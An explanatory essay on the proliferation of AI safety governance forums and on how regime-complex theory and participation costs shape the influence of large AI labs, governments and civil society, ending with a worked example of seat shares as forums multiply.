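# Forum proliferation in AI safety governance and who gets to take part

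## The forums and what it means to take part in them

Forum proliferation in AI safety governance is the growth in the number of places where governments, companies and others make rules for advanced artificial intelligence. A forum is any standing body or recurring process in which people discuss or decide rules, standards, tests or commitments for AI. Examples include a committee that drafts a technical standard, a yearly summit of ministers, an association of companies and a United Nations dialogue. Much of their work concerns safety, which means trying to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Researchers count more than a hundred international institutions that help govern AI, and none outranks the rest.

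AI safety rules come from many forums at once. Taking part in them requires staff time, money and technical knowledge, and some forums also require an invitation. An organisation's participation capacity is how much it has of these things. Large labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have a lot of it. Many governments have little, and so does most of civil society, the non-profit organisations outside government and business such as consumer groups, trade unions and rights groups. The worry is capture, in which a rule-making body serves the companies it ought to govern. Many forums are not necessarily worse in this respect than one, because companies could also capture a single central body and would then have to do it only once.

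### Five kinds of forum

Scholars have sorted these bodies in several ways. Schmitt's *Mapping global AI governance* places initiatives in a two-by-two grid according to who drives them and whether they sit inside an existing organisation. Anyone deciding where to send staff will find it more useful to know what a forum produces, who may join and how binding its output is.

| Kind of forum | Example | What it produces | Who may join | How binding |
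|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | ISO, the International Organization for Standardization | Technical standards, agreed by consensus | Experts whom national standards bodies send | Voluntary, until a law or contract relies on them |
| AI safety institute | UK AI Security Institute | Tests of advanced models, testing methods, research | Government staff; companies and researchers by agreement | Mostly voluntary |
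| Summit | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Declarations and company pledges | Guests of the host government | Not binding |
| Industry forum | Frontier Model Forum (founders: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI) | Shared practices and technical reports | Companies that meet the members' criteria | As far as members choose |
| Intergovernmental body | OECD, UNESCO, United Nations | Principles, reports, now and then a treaty | Member states; others as advisers or observers | Mostly not binding; a treaty binds the states that ratify it |

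The last column needs some care because a voluntary text can acquire force later, and standards are the clearest case. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion among officials and experts. One speaker said that public debate leads to principles, principles to regulation, and regulation to standards that show companies how to comply, with assurance and certification coming last. European Union product law formally links regulation to standards. A company that follows the official European standards for the EU's AI Act, which a committee called JTC 21 drafts, is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. Few companies will pass up that presumption, so the people who write the voluntary standards have a large say in what the law demands in practice.

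Declarations seldom travel so far. The philosopher Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, offers a test for telling a declaration that prepares the way for binding rules from one that stands in for them. He looks for four things:

- a sunset clause or a review mechanism;
- an explicit role as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timeline;
- specific duties for identifiable actors;
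- some obligation to monitor or report.

He thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for rules, though even one with all four may achieve nothing if political will fails. By this test, he judges the UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and the declarations from the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi summits to be mostly substitutes. Only the OECD's principles, which are backed by peer review, arguably pass. The test covers wording and formal mechanisms, so a declaration could fail it and still have changed what governments did at home. But his conclusions fit a broader observation by Chatham House, the London think tank, that most international institutions lack the means to enforce anything on AI.

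Safety institutes are harder to classify because they are government bodies, yet few of them can compel a company to hand over a model. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes the great majority of work labelled as safety as voluntary and led by industry. It adds that firms such as Scale AI set, or helped to set, many of the validation standards at the British and American institutes. AI Now is a critic of the industry, and its phrase "set by or done in collaboration with" covers anything from writing a test to commenting on one.

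Entry rules vary even for governments. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) codes fifteen prominent instruments and institutions by their conditions for entry. Only four are open to any state, and China leads two of those. Four admit states that share certain values, three are regional, three are clubs, and one, the OECD principles, selects by capability. The study also gives each case one point each for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The EU's AI Act scores five, the OECD principles four, and the Bletchley and Seoul summits two each. The researchers based the scores on their own reading of public documents and did not formally check whether other coders would agree. Still, the scores suggest that an outsider can find out how to get a proposal considered by a body with voting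 rules and a secretariat, whereas at a summit the answer depends largely on the host.

### From the OECD principles to the end of 2026

- 2019: The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for AI. The G20 governments then committed themselves to principles drawn from that set.
- 2020 and 2021: A group of mostly advanced economies launched the Global Partnership on AI. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted their recommendation on AI ethics.
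- 2023: Four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. The G7 governments issued a code of conduct for AI developers through their Hiroshima process. In November, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain and the United States announced the first safety institutes.
- 2024: The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI with more than 120 co-sponsors. Governments met again in Seoul, the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature, and the safety institutes formed an international network.
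- 2025: The summit series moved to Paris. In August the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
- 2026: Eighty-eight countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi declaration. The UN panel's 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February, and in July China's World AI Cooperation Organization launched with 29 signatories, as Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reported. The Global Dialogue met in Geneva the same month.

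New forums have mostly joined the old ones without replacing them, although the Global Partnership merged with the OECD's own AI programme in 2024. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) lists the Hiroshima process, the OECD's work and the summit series as continuing alongside the UN dialogue. That dialogue alone involved months of consultations on several continents, a two-day session in Geneva and an 18-page summary by its co-chairs on 8 September, and its second session follows in New York in May 2027. An organisation that wanted to follow only the main state-led events in 2026 needed someone in New Delhi in February and in Geneva in July, not counting anyone it sent to a standards committee.

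### How many forums, and how they relate

Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no agreed ranking among them. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term in 2004, in a study of the rules on plant genetic resources. The opposite is centralisation, in which one institution houses most of the governance of a subject. Some people wanted AI governance to be centralised. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. In March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* forecast a regime complex instead of a single institution, and so far the forecast has been correct.

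A developer that wants to document how it manages risk may look to the G7's reporting framework, the EU's AI Act, a voluntary framework from the American standards agency NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. These documents overlap heavily, and participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise wanted maps showing firms how compliance with one largely satisfies the others. No institution has the authority to decide which one takes precedence. Floridi says the same of the whole field, where no single body has the jurisdiction, let alone the capacity, to override or coordinate the others. This allows forum shopping, which means choosing, leaving or creating a forum because it is likely to give the result one wants.

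Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg made the most systematic count in their 2025 paper on the emerging regime complex for AI. According to Guey and colleagues, the three coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only weak differentiation in the work they do. In a related conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith describes a regime complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy. These are roughly the number of institutions, how much they differ in kind, how closely they overlap, and whether any has authority over others. He uses a new dataset of international AI institutions to track these dimensions from 2015 to 2024. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, applies the same established dimensions and compares AI with other transnational issues.

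All three findings bear on who can take part. The concentration in Europe probably makes attendance cheaper for a group in Brussels than for one in Nairobi. Weak differentiation means that several forums do similar work, but without a hierarchy among them, a small organisation cannot know in advance which forum's text will matter. It is therefore safer to follow several, and only some organisations can pay for that. The count of forums is probably too low for the end of 2026, because the coding stopped before the newest bodies appeared.

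Other figures measure things other than the number of institutions. One often-cited survey found 84 documents containing AI ethics principles by 2019. Tanner and colleagues describe a scheme that sorts policy instruments into layers by how abstract they are, and it grew from eight layers to fifteen between 2020 and 2025. More documents and layers give compliance officers more to read, but they don't add meetings to attend. The number of institutions is a better guide to who can take part, though even that overstates the burden for an organisation with a narrow interest.

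### Access, presence and influence

"Taking part" covers three separate things: access (permission to attend), presence (attending and doing the work) and influence (changing the outcome). In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) likewise distinguish non-state actors' access from their actual participation, which depends largely on money.

A small digital rights group may have access to a forum without taking part in it. Its national standards body may be willing to put the group's expert on an AI committee, but the group has three employees and the committee meets for years. Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise described ISO's processes as relatively inaccessible to civil society and small organisations. These are practitioners' opinions, reported anonymously under the meeting's rules, and attendance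 data would be better evidence. States can be in the same position. According to Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI, even though the number of frameworks keeps growing.

A non-profit can speak at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance without having influence. Civil society, universities and industry all take part, and the Dialogue's website has a registration page for attendees. But member states lead the process, and two ambassadors wrote the summary of its first session. Natorski finds the same pattern across the intergovernmental forums he studied, partly by attending them. Companies and non-profits take part, while states decide on the agenda, negotiation and implementation. This gives a large lab the same formal standing as a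 rights group. The lab may still have more informal influence, since a delegation short of technical staff has reason to listen to the people who build the models, and a study of formal powers would miss that.

An organization can also have influence without taking part in a forum. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, sets a common way for AI agents to use outside tools and data. As other developers adopted it, one lab's design became a shared baseline before any international committee had agreed a standard for the purpose. Attendance lists, the most common kind of evidence in this field, would miss this influence because they record only who was present. To show influence, a researcher has to compare drafts, trace who proposed which change, or find a decision that went against what the other participants wanted.

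### Large labs and large technology companies

Much of the evidence on participation uses the terms "industry" or "Big Tech", which blur the distinction between large technology companies and large labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A large technology company is a multinational such as Microsoft, IBM or Huawei, which may or may not also develop frontier models. These companies have sent engineers to standards committees for decades, since long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A study that finds multinationals filling a committee's seats therefore shows that size and experience help companies get seats, but not that a large lab took part.

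The two groups can also want different things. A company that sells software to banks and hospitals may want a standard it can certify its products against. A lab may care more about who tests a new model before release, and what happens if the model fails. They probably agree on other matters, such as keeping compliance cheap. Google is harder to classify because it belongs to both groups. A delegate with a Google badge may work on cloud security and have no connection with Google DeepMind.

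The complaint about safety institutes shows how easy it is to confuse one kind of company with another. The AI Now Institute names Scale AI, which supplies training data and model evaluations and is neither a large lab nor a multinational on the scale of Microsoft. Its part in setting test standards is evidence of a supplier's influence. Showing that the labs among its customers gained anything from the arrangement would require separate proof.

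## Regime complexity and the advantage of powerful actors

Political scientists were debating overlapping institutions long before the first AI summit, drawing on evidence from trade, seeds, medicines, refugees and elections. Some expect the overlap to favour whoever has the most money, staff and alternatives. Others have found poor countries and campaign groups using it to their own advantage. Nearly all of this research is about governments, so it needs some adjusting before it is much use for understanding AI companies.

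### Five sets of rules for plant genes

Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, traced how the ownership of plant genes changed over the twentieth century. Plant genetic resources are seed varieties, plant extracts and the genetic codes they contain. For most of history anyone could take them freely. By the end of the 1990s governments treated the genes of wild plants as national property, and companies could hold patents or similar rights over improved plants. No single negotiation produced this change. It came out of five sets of institutions:

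- a 1961 convention on the rights of commercial plant breeders;
- the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO);
- an international network of crop research centres with their own gene banks;
- the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992;
- the agreement on intellectual property of the World Trade Organization (WTO), known as TRIPS, concluded in 1994.

By the 1990s more than a dozen intergovernmental committees worked on plant genetic resources, and none of the treaties took precedence over the others. Raustiala and Victor expected four things of such an arrangement. They expected negotiators to inherit existing rules instead of starting afresh, and to look for the forum that suits them best. They also expected contradictions to build up at the boundaries between institutions, and governments to settle many of these while putting the rules into practice, because agreeing the details across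 several institutions in advance is too hard. The history of plant genetic resources fits all four expectations, although a single case can illustrate them better than it can test them.

Both sides in the dispute shopped for a favourable forum. In 1983 developing countries, which dominated the FAO, used it to declare all plant genetic resources, including the improved varieties that companies sold, a common heritage. The declaration was not binding, eight industrialised countries entered formal reservations, and Raustiala and Victor call it largely a symbolic victory. The United States took its own case to the trade negotiations, where it could offer access to its market in return for concessions. TRIPS then required every WTO member to protect new plant varieties or risk trade sanctions.

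The choice of forum also affects the outcome because it influences whom each government sends. The biodiversity convention and the WTO had roughly the same member states, yet their rules on genetic resources had conflicting aims. Environment ministries ran the convention, trade ministries ran the WTO, and non-profits could get into the convention far more easily. The same may well happen in AI, where one government might send its culture ministry to UNESCO and a security agency to a meeting of safety institutes.

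### How overlap changes strategy

Alter and Meunier (2007), in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, collected essays on how overlap had changed politics in six fields. Their own introduction, which appeared in its final form in 2009, separates three tactics:

- Forum shopping, in their narrow sense of the term, means picking the venue most likely to give a favourable decision on one particular problem.
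- Strategic inconsistency means creating a rule in one institution that contradicts a rule in another, in order to weaken the other rule or force a renegotiation.
- Regime shifting means moving rule-making to a different institution over several years, with the aim of changing the whole system of rules.

Alter and Meunier decline to say whom overlap favours in general, because the essays point both ways. They note that when there are too many rules for anyone to follow, governments lean on the lawyers, experts and non-profits who can explain them. More meetings also bring the same few specialists together repeatedly. They come to trust one another and solve problems faster, but they may stop listening to outsiders. Alter and Meunier therefore warn that opening a forum to more "stakeholders" could mainly help those who already have connections.

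They also limit the claim to cases where governments have a real dispute. When governments agree on the problem and the solution, they quickly align the rules, and overlap makes little difference.

### Drezner's argument and the objections to it

In *Regime Proliferation and World Politics* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner makes the fullest case that overlapping institutions favour the strong. He agrees with many of his opponents that a single, coherent institution can restrain a strong state by setting one well-known rule, so that everybody notices when somebody breaks it. But he argues that this effect reverses as institutions multiply, until power decides outcomes as it does when there are no institutions. He derives this pattern from theory and does not measure it.

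He argues first that every additional institution gives governments another set of rules to appeal to and another place to take a dispute. After the financial crises of the 1990s, for example, the G7 governments moved decisions on financial rules from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which already favored them, to a new Financial Stability Forum that favored them even more.

Christina Davis, in her essay on trade in Alter and Meunier's collection, thinks governments have less choice of forum than one would expect from the number of institutions. A government that wants to protect its farmers can refuse to discuss farming in a two-country deal, so the hardest disputes tend to end up at the WTO. NAFTA, the regional trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, had its own procedure for disputes between governments. The three countries used it three times, and filed 28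 complaints against each other at the WTO. Davis's figures are about enforcing existing rules, where the WTO had a clear advantage. Governments seem to have moved more freely between forums when making new rules.

A choice of forums is of little use to states that lack the means to act on it. Drezner argues that strong states are better able to create institutions and to punish those who break the rules. They can also threaten to move to another forum. When world trade talks stalled in the early 1990s, the United States pressed ahead with regional agreements, and other countries returned to the talks because they feared exclusion. Davis notes that such a threat is credible only if the alternative covers a large economic area.

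Sometimes an institution adapts to keep its powerful members interested. Alexander Betts, in the same collection, describes how richer states moved discussions about refugees to migration bodies outside the UN. The UN refugee agency responded by expanding its work to include migration and protecting people displaced within their own countries, partly to stay relevant to those states.

Yet some fairly weak governments have shopped for forums very successfully. In an essay for Alter and Meunier, Judith Kelley examines election monitors, who need an invitation from the government whose election they judge. In 1992 Kenya's government invited the Commonwealth Secretariat, from which it expected a friendly verdict, and refused two American organisations. After Zimbabwe's election in 2002, a state-controlled newspaper counted 24 favourable teams of observers against nine unfavourable ones and declared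 that the minority should accept the majority's view. In a dataset of 577 monitoring missions between 1980 and 2004, Kelley found 22 that endorsed an election another monitor had denounced, and 34 more that stayed ambiguous about one. Neither Kenya nor Zimbabwe was a great power, but both had considerable influence over the verdicts because they controlled which monitors came in.

Drezner's next premise is that legal and technical expertise matters more as rules multiply. A large bureaucracy can absorb the extra work, whereas many poorer countries are short of trained specialists. Davis illustrates the level of expertise involved with the American delegates to the Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards. They held doctorates in science or agricultural economics. Developing countries are more often absent from standards bodies altogether.

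According to Davis's essay, countries that lack expertise can borrow some of it by sharing notes within coalitions, putting staff from non-profits on their delegations, and getting help from the Advisory Centre on WTO Law. Drezner replies that hiring foreign lawyers turns a shortage of skilled people into a shortage of money, and that non-profits are an imperfect substitute. Borrowed expertise probably works better for a single lawsuit than for a committee that meets for years.

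He also argues that overlap dilutes the blame for breaking any one rule. If two institutions have conflicting rules, a government can break one while claiming to follow the other. The United States and the EU did something like this over genetically modified food. The United States appealed to WTO rules, which require a country that restricts a food to show scientific proof of harm. The EU appealed to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which allows restrictions as a precaution. Each could present itself as the party that respected international law.

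Davis draws the opposite conclusion, because each further agreement is another occasion on which a bad reputation can hurt a government. Concern about China's record on TRIPS slowed its trade talks with Japan, and Russia's poor compliance with earlier intellectual property agreements delayed its entry to the WTO. Drezner replies that, according to research on reputation, it constrains governments less than scholars used to think. In both of Davis's examples, the country with the poor record wanted something from the governments judging that record. Reputation is likely to matter less to a government that can do without the next agreement.

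Drezner concludes from all this that outcomes shift in favour of powerful actors. His comparison is weak because he sets overlapping institutions against a single institution that binds strong states, when strong states also dominate single institutions. In the talks that produced TRIPS, the United States, the European Communities, Japan and Canada kept developing countries out of key drafting sessions and then presented them with a finished package. In one of Drezner's own examples, Antigua and Barbuda, a small country, won a clear ruling from a single institution, the WTO, against the American ban on offshore internet gambling, but had almost no means of enforcing it.

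A shift towards power can also have results that many people would welcome. Drezner cites Emilie Hafner-Burton's finding that human rights clauses in American and European trade agreements did more for human rights than UN treaties did. Strong states had chosen both the forum and which rights to press. Drezner supports his general claim that strong states gain from overlap with short illustrations and one detailed case. These make the claim credible, but they are too few to establish how often strong states gain.

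### Fragmentation as a deliberate strategy

Drezner mostly describes strong states exploiting a crowded field that grew for many reasons. Benvenisti and Downs (2007) go further in *The Empire's New Clothes*, arguing that the fragmentation of international law is only partly an accident, and that powerful states work to maintain it because open hierarchy has become hard to defend.

Benvenisti and Downs argue that fragmentation helps powerful states in three ways. Institutions with narrow remits make it harder for weaker countries to form coalitions across subjects, in which one country might support another on farming in return for support on medicines. Unclear boundaries make it difficult for courts and other legal bodies to fit the rules back together. And because the arrangement looks unplanned, nobody holds the powerful states responsible for its faults. They conclude that the resulting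 order serves powerful states and that only those states can change it.

It is hard to prove from outcomes that powerful states fragment governance deliberately, and election monitoring does not fit that explanation well. At the end of the Cold War, many Western governments wanted the UN to take a larger role in monitoring, but many other states hesitated because they saw a threat to their sovereignty. The UN's mandate stayed narrow, and regional organisations and non-profits filled the gap, even though powerful states had favoured more centralisation. Alter and Meunier list further causes of fragmentation that require no deliberate strategy, such as talks on one topic spilling over into the next or a smaller group of countries wanting to go further than the rest.

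The point about narrow remits is stronger, because it holds whether or not anyone made the remits narrow on purpose. A long dispute over patented medicines lends it some support.

### What weaker states gained over patents

TRIPS itself resulted from a change of forum. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a specialised UN agency, had been the usual place to negotiate patents and copyright. The United States and the European Communities, under pressure from their own industries, moved the negotiations into the trade system. Any country that wanted to join the WTO then had to accept strong intellectual property rights. Many developing countries did so without properly considering the drawbacks.

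The legal scholar Laurence Helfer set out the idea of regime shifting in 2004 to describe what happened next, and he summarises it in Alter and Meunier's collection. Developing countries took their objections to the World Health Organization (WHO), the FAO, the biodiversity convention and the UN's human rights bodies. These places suited them for several reasons:

- Bodies concerned with health, food or biodiversity were inclined to sympathise with complaints about patents.
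- Industrialised countries had either stayed away or sent ministries that cared less about intellectual property. The United States, for instance, never ratified the biodiversity convention.
- Non-profits that opposed TRIPS could take part and help to plan the campaign.

In these forums the developing countries produced recommendations and treaty texts that conflicted with TRIPS, then took them back to the WTO. They could bargain there as a bloc because they had already agreed on their proposals. They could also present the proposals as an attempt to reconcile WTO rules with texts that governments had endorsed elsewhere, which was easier to defend than asking to be released from a treaty they had signed.

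In November 2001, at a ministerial meeting in Doha, a coalition of more than fifty developing countries and their non-profit allies got much of what it wanted. The Doha Declaration affirmed that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health, including by promoting access to medicines for all. WTO members then widened the rules on compulsory licences through a decision in 2003 and a permanent amendment in 2005. Under a compulsory licence, a government allows a patented drug to be produced without the owner's consent.

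Drezner treats the declaration as a hard test for his theory, since the United States and the EU had both wanted something narrower and could in principle have gone elsewhere. He uses "viscosity", a term from physics, for the difficulty of changing forum, which was unusually high in late 2001. An attempt to launch a round of trade talks had collapsed in Seattle in 1999. After the attacks of 11 September, the American government badly wanted a success, both for the world economy and for its own standing as a leader. Developing countries made clear that there would be no new round without concessions on medicines.

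This fits Benvenisti and Downs's argument about narrow remits. The Doha agenda also covered textiles, farm subsidies and investment, so developing countries had something valuable to withhold. A body dealing only with patents would have given them much less to bargain with. But Drezner adds that the linkage worked only because a new round of trade talks was at stake. At other times WTO members could keep awkward subjects apart.

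The gains shrank once the pressure eased. The United States and European governments wrote terms stricter than those of TRIPS into trade agreements with individual countries and regions. The most prominent protects the data from drug trials. A company that makes a generic copy normally relies on the original manufacturer's data to show that the drug is safe. If it is barred from using that data for five years or more, it has to wait or repeat the tests, even where the patent is no obstacle. Other clauses removed options that TRIPS had left open, such as designing a law on plant varieties to suit local farmers.

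By 2006 Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières had both concluded that the declaration was failing to bring affordable medicines to poor countries. Drezner, in his closing essay for the collection, calls such victories ephemeral, though he concedes that the strong states would have preferred no declaration. Alter and Meunier judge the outcome more favorably, because developing countries kept more flexibility than American and European industries would have liked and could resist some of the pressure for stricter terms. These assessments all date from the declaration's first eight years, so they don't cover its later effects. On this evidence, developing countries won the wording of the rule but then lost part of its practical value.

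Winning took dozens of governments, help from specialised non-profits and work in at least four institutions over several years. The political scientist Amandine Orsini, who has studied forestry and genetic resources, calls non-state organisations that work in several institutions at once "multi-forum actors". A group with only enough staff to attend the WHO could have helped draft a text there, but would have needed someone else to take it to the WTO.

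### Conditions that change the result

The cases point in different directions, and how the institutions relate to each other may help explain why. Tyler Pratt has studied deference, in which one international organisation accepts another's authority over a matter and does not issue a rival rule. When organisations defer to each other, actors have fewer competing rules to choose from, even if no treaty ranks the organisations. Henning and Pratt compare regime complexes by their hierarchy and by their differentiation, meaning how far the institutions do different work.

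Forum shopping should be easiest where institutions have little hierarchy and little differentiation. An actor that fails in one forum can then ask for the same thing in another, and neither forum's decision outranks the other's. AI governance as a whole looks like this, since Geith and his co-authors found no hierarchy among its institutions and only weak differentiation. European standards are one exception. European law relies on the standards that the committee JTC 21 drafts, so a company selling in Europe cannot easily avoid them by appealing to another body's text. In such cases, a seat on the committee matters more than the ability to choose between forums.

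Bargaining conditions also mattered in the Doha case, where weaker countries did best when many subjects were negotiated together and the stronger side needed an agreement by a certain date. A deadline without such leverage may not help them much. Raustiala and Victor found that large negotiations with a public deadline usually ended in an agreement, but often in vague wording that put off the hard questions. AI summits have similar deadlines. If their declarations are vague for the same reason, much depends on who interprets them afterwards.

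Drezner also suggests that the more easily a powerful interest can capture an individual institution, the more overlap will encourage opportunism. He cites the idea that capture leads the losers to set up rival bodies. If so, a large number of forums may partly result from capture, and people who want to close the newer ones should first find out why they were founded.

### From states to companies

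Companies appear in this research mainly as an influence on governments. Alter and Meunier do suggest, following Drezner, that complexity may help firms that can hire expensive lawyers, along with the best-resourced states and the most organised activists, but they do not test this. Several parts of the theory need to change before it can apply to a large AI lab.

A company cannot vote in a treaty body or create one, so it usually needs a government to act for it. Pharmaceutical and entertainment companies got intellectual property into the trade talks by persuading Washington. The seed industry was too weak to do this alone and benefited from powerful allies. A large lab's influence over intergovernmental forums therefore depends heavily on whether its home government agrees with it. Some treaties do give companies a direct role. NAFTA let them challenge certain import duties before special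 panels, which resolved more than a hundred disputes. But these companies were contesting decisions under existing rules, not writing new ones.

But companies can found their own forums, such as the Frontier Model Forum. The rules they write there are voluntary unless a body with more authority adopts them. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, which grew out of a G7 summit and has no founding treaty, wrote forty recommendations against money laundering. The treaty-based IMF later checked whether countries followed them. Drezner uses this case to show how strong states can write rules in an informal body and have a formal one monitor them. An industry forum might achieve something similar if regulators adopted its testing practices, but it would have to persuade them first, whereas the G7 governments already had great influence within the IMF.

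A state that stays out of a treaty also escapes most of the treaty's obligations, whereas a company that ignores a voluntary forum remains subject to the law wherever it does business. The company's strongest threat is to withhold something, such as a product from a market or an unreleased model from outside testers. In this respect a large lab resembles the governments in Kelley's study more than it resembles the United States in a trade dispute. Unless the law requires otherwise, it can decide which evaluators to admit, and if they disagree, it can quote the one it prefers.

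The premise about expertise applies most easily to AI governance, and it may be stronger for large labs than for states. A ministry with enough money can hire trade lawyers, but it will find it much harder to hire people who know how an unreleased model behaves, because most of them work for the company that built it. Companies also do much of the work of putting vague commitments into practice, so a lab that has promised to test its models "appropriately" will be the first to decide what that means.

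Overlap may dilute blame for states, but it is less clear whether it does so for companies. A lab can point to whichever framework it follows, much as the United States and the EU did over genetically modified food. But its reputation also depends on customers, investors and its own staff, and the research on trade agreements offers little guidance on how they would react.

Finally, the strong side in the medicines dispute was fairly united. The United States and the EU wanted much the same patent rules, so moving to bilateral agreements served both. Large labs, by contrast, compete with each other, so Drezner's argument is most worrying on the questions where they agree. On a question that divides them, such as how strictly to test models before release, several forums could let them block one another.

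## Participation capacity and how its costs add up

One argument against overlapping forums is that large labs can afford to attend more of them than other organisations can. Some costs of attending recur with each forum, but an organisation pays other costs only once and can use the result in all of them.

### What taking part costs

| Cost | What it pays for | How often an organisation pays it |
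|---|---|---|
| Fees | Membership of a forum, or of the national body that sends experts to it | Every year, in each forum that charges |
| Travel | Fares, hotels and visas | For every meeting in person |
| Staff hours | Reading drafts, writing comments, attending meetings, talking to other members between them | Continuously, in every forum |
| Technical knowledge | Understanding how AI models work and fail, and how to test them | Mostly once, with regular updating |
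| Procedural knowledge | Knowing when a draft is still open to change, and who can change it | Once in each forum |
| Continuity | Keeping the same person on a subject for years | Continuously, in every forum |
| Standing | A reputation that makes hosts and chairs want the organisation there | Partly once, although each forum has its own entry rules |

For most organisations, staff time probably costs more than fees or flights. A committee that meets three times a year also circulates drafts between meetings, and a delegate who hasn't read them can contribute little at the next one. Organisations can reuse some work across forums, such as a good paper on testing models for dangerous abilities, but someone still has to adapt the paper slightly to each forum's draft and argue for it there.

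Travel costs depend heavily on where an organisation is based. According to *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, part of a report by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, high fares and strict visa rules make it harder for groups from the Global South to attend the AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue. Some meetings offer no way to join online. Even when a meeting does, a poor internet connection can make it hard to take part, as a respondent in South Sudan told CIVICUS.

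Technical knowledge is the main requirement that an organisation can meet once. A large lab has to do little to meet it, because it already employs the people who build and test its models. A non-profit has to hire, train or borrow such people. One respondent in Nigeria told CIVICUS that the country lacks local experts who can audit AI systems, so a bigger salary budget would not solve the problem quickly. Some of the knowledge also cannot be bought. In the same survey, 38% of respondents said that developers' silence about how their systems work was an obstacle to holding them to account.

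Procedural knowledge carries over less well between forums. A delegate who has learned how ISO ballots work still knows little about how a summit's host decides whom to invite.

It is easy to underestimate how long groups must stay involved. A coalition of 150 civil society groups worked on the EU's AI Act and had to keep working after it passed, because the European Commission proposed delaying parts of it and weakening some of its safeguards. A group whose grant ended with the final vote would have missed this second round of work.

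Of the things a group needs to take part in a forum, standing, or permission to participate, is the one that money secures least reliably. Federica Marconi, a researcher at Italy's Institute of International Affairs, says in CIVICUS's *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool* that some multilateral forums restrict civil society entirely, while others have formal channels for it. The European Commission held five workshops while preparing changes to EU digital law, including the AI Act. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counts 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 attendees. LobbyControl campaigns for limits on corporate lobbying, and its count does not distinguish groups that the Commission did not invite from groups that had nobody to send.

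### A worked example

In this invented example, following one forum properly takes half a staff-year, and each forum gives every organisation one seat. Five large labs have 20 policy staff each, and 20 non-profits have 1.5 each. A lab can therefore follow up to 40 forums and a non-profit up to three, and each organisation attends as many as it can.

| Number of forums | Labs' seats | NGOs' seats | All seats | Labs' share |
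|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 60 | 75 | 20% |
| 12 | 60 | 60 | 120 | 50% |
| 40 | 200 | 60 | 260 | 77% |

With three forums, every organisation can attend all of them. After that the NGOs have no staff left, so each further forum adds five seats for the labs and none for the NGOs. For *n* forums, with *n* between 3 and 40, the labs' share of the seats is 5*n* / (5*n* + 60), which simplifies to *n* / (*n* + 12). Their share rises from 20% at three forums to 77% at 40, and more than half of that rise comes from the first nine additional forums. Beyond 40 the labs have no staff left either, and their share stops growing.

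With 40 forums, the labs hold 77% of the seats, which matches their share of policy staff (100 out of 130). The shares match because every organisation's staff are fully occupied, so seats are distributed in proportion to staff. With three forums, the one-seat rule keeps the labs' share of seats far below their share of staff. They can use only 7.5 of their 100 staff-years, while the NGOs use all 30 of theirs. Proliferation removes that limit because the labs can send people they already employ to each new forum.

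The number of seats a participant holds measures its presence but not its influence. The one-seat rule is also looser in practice, because a company can send delegates to a standards committee through several countries.

### Changing the assumptions

The result depends on the NGOs acting separately. Between them they have enough staff to put two NGOs in twenty of the forums and one in each of the other twenty. The labs would still hold 77% of the seats, but every forum would have at least one NGO. If all twenty NGOs chose the same three forums, the labs would have the other 37 to themselves. Dividing up the forums could matter a lot in bodies that decide by consensus, where one well-prepared objector can sometimes hold up a text. It also requires trust, because each NGO would have to let others speak for it in most forums, and a consumer group and a trade union may not want the same thing.

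The number of forums matters much less if only three of them affect the outcome and everyone knows which three. The NGOs would all go to those three, and the labs would hold 20% of the seats there. Brazil's debate over a national AI law was roughly like this, because everyone could see which bill mattered. Civil society groups with far less money than the companies successfully resisted a first draft that they thought favoured industry. CIVICUS adds that the more comprehensive bill that followed had still not become law, and that companies had increased their pressure on lawmakers.

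Now suppose that only three of the 40 forums matter but nobody can tell which. If each NGO picks three at random, an important forum will have an average of 1.5 NGOs, against five labs, and about a one in five chance of having no NGOs. A lab doesn't have to guess, because it can attend all 40. AI governance is probably closer to this case than to Brazil's, since no authority ranks its institutions. An official European standard, though, is fairly likely to matter.

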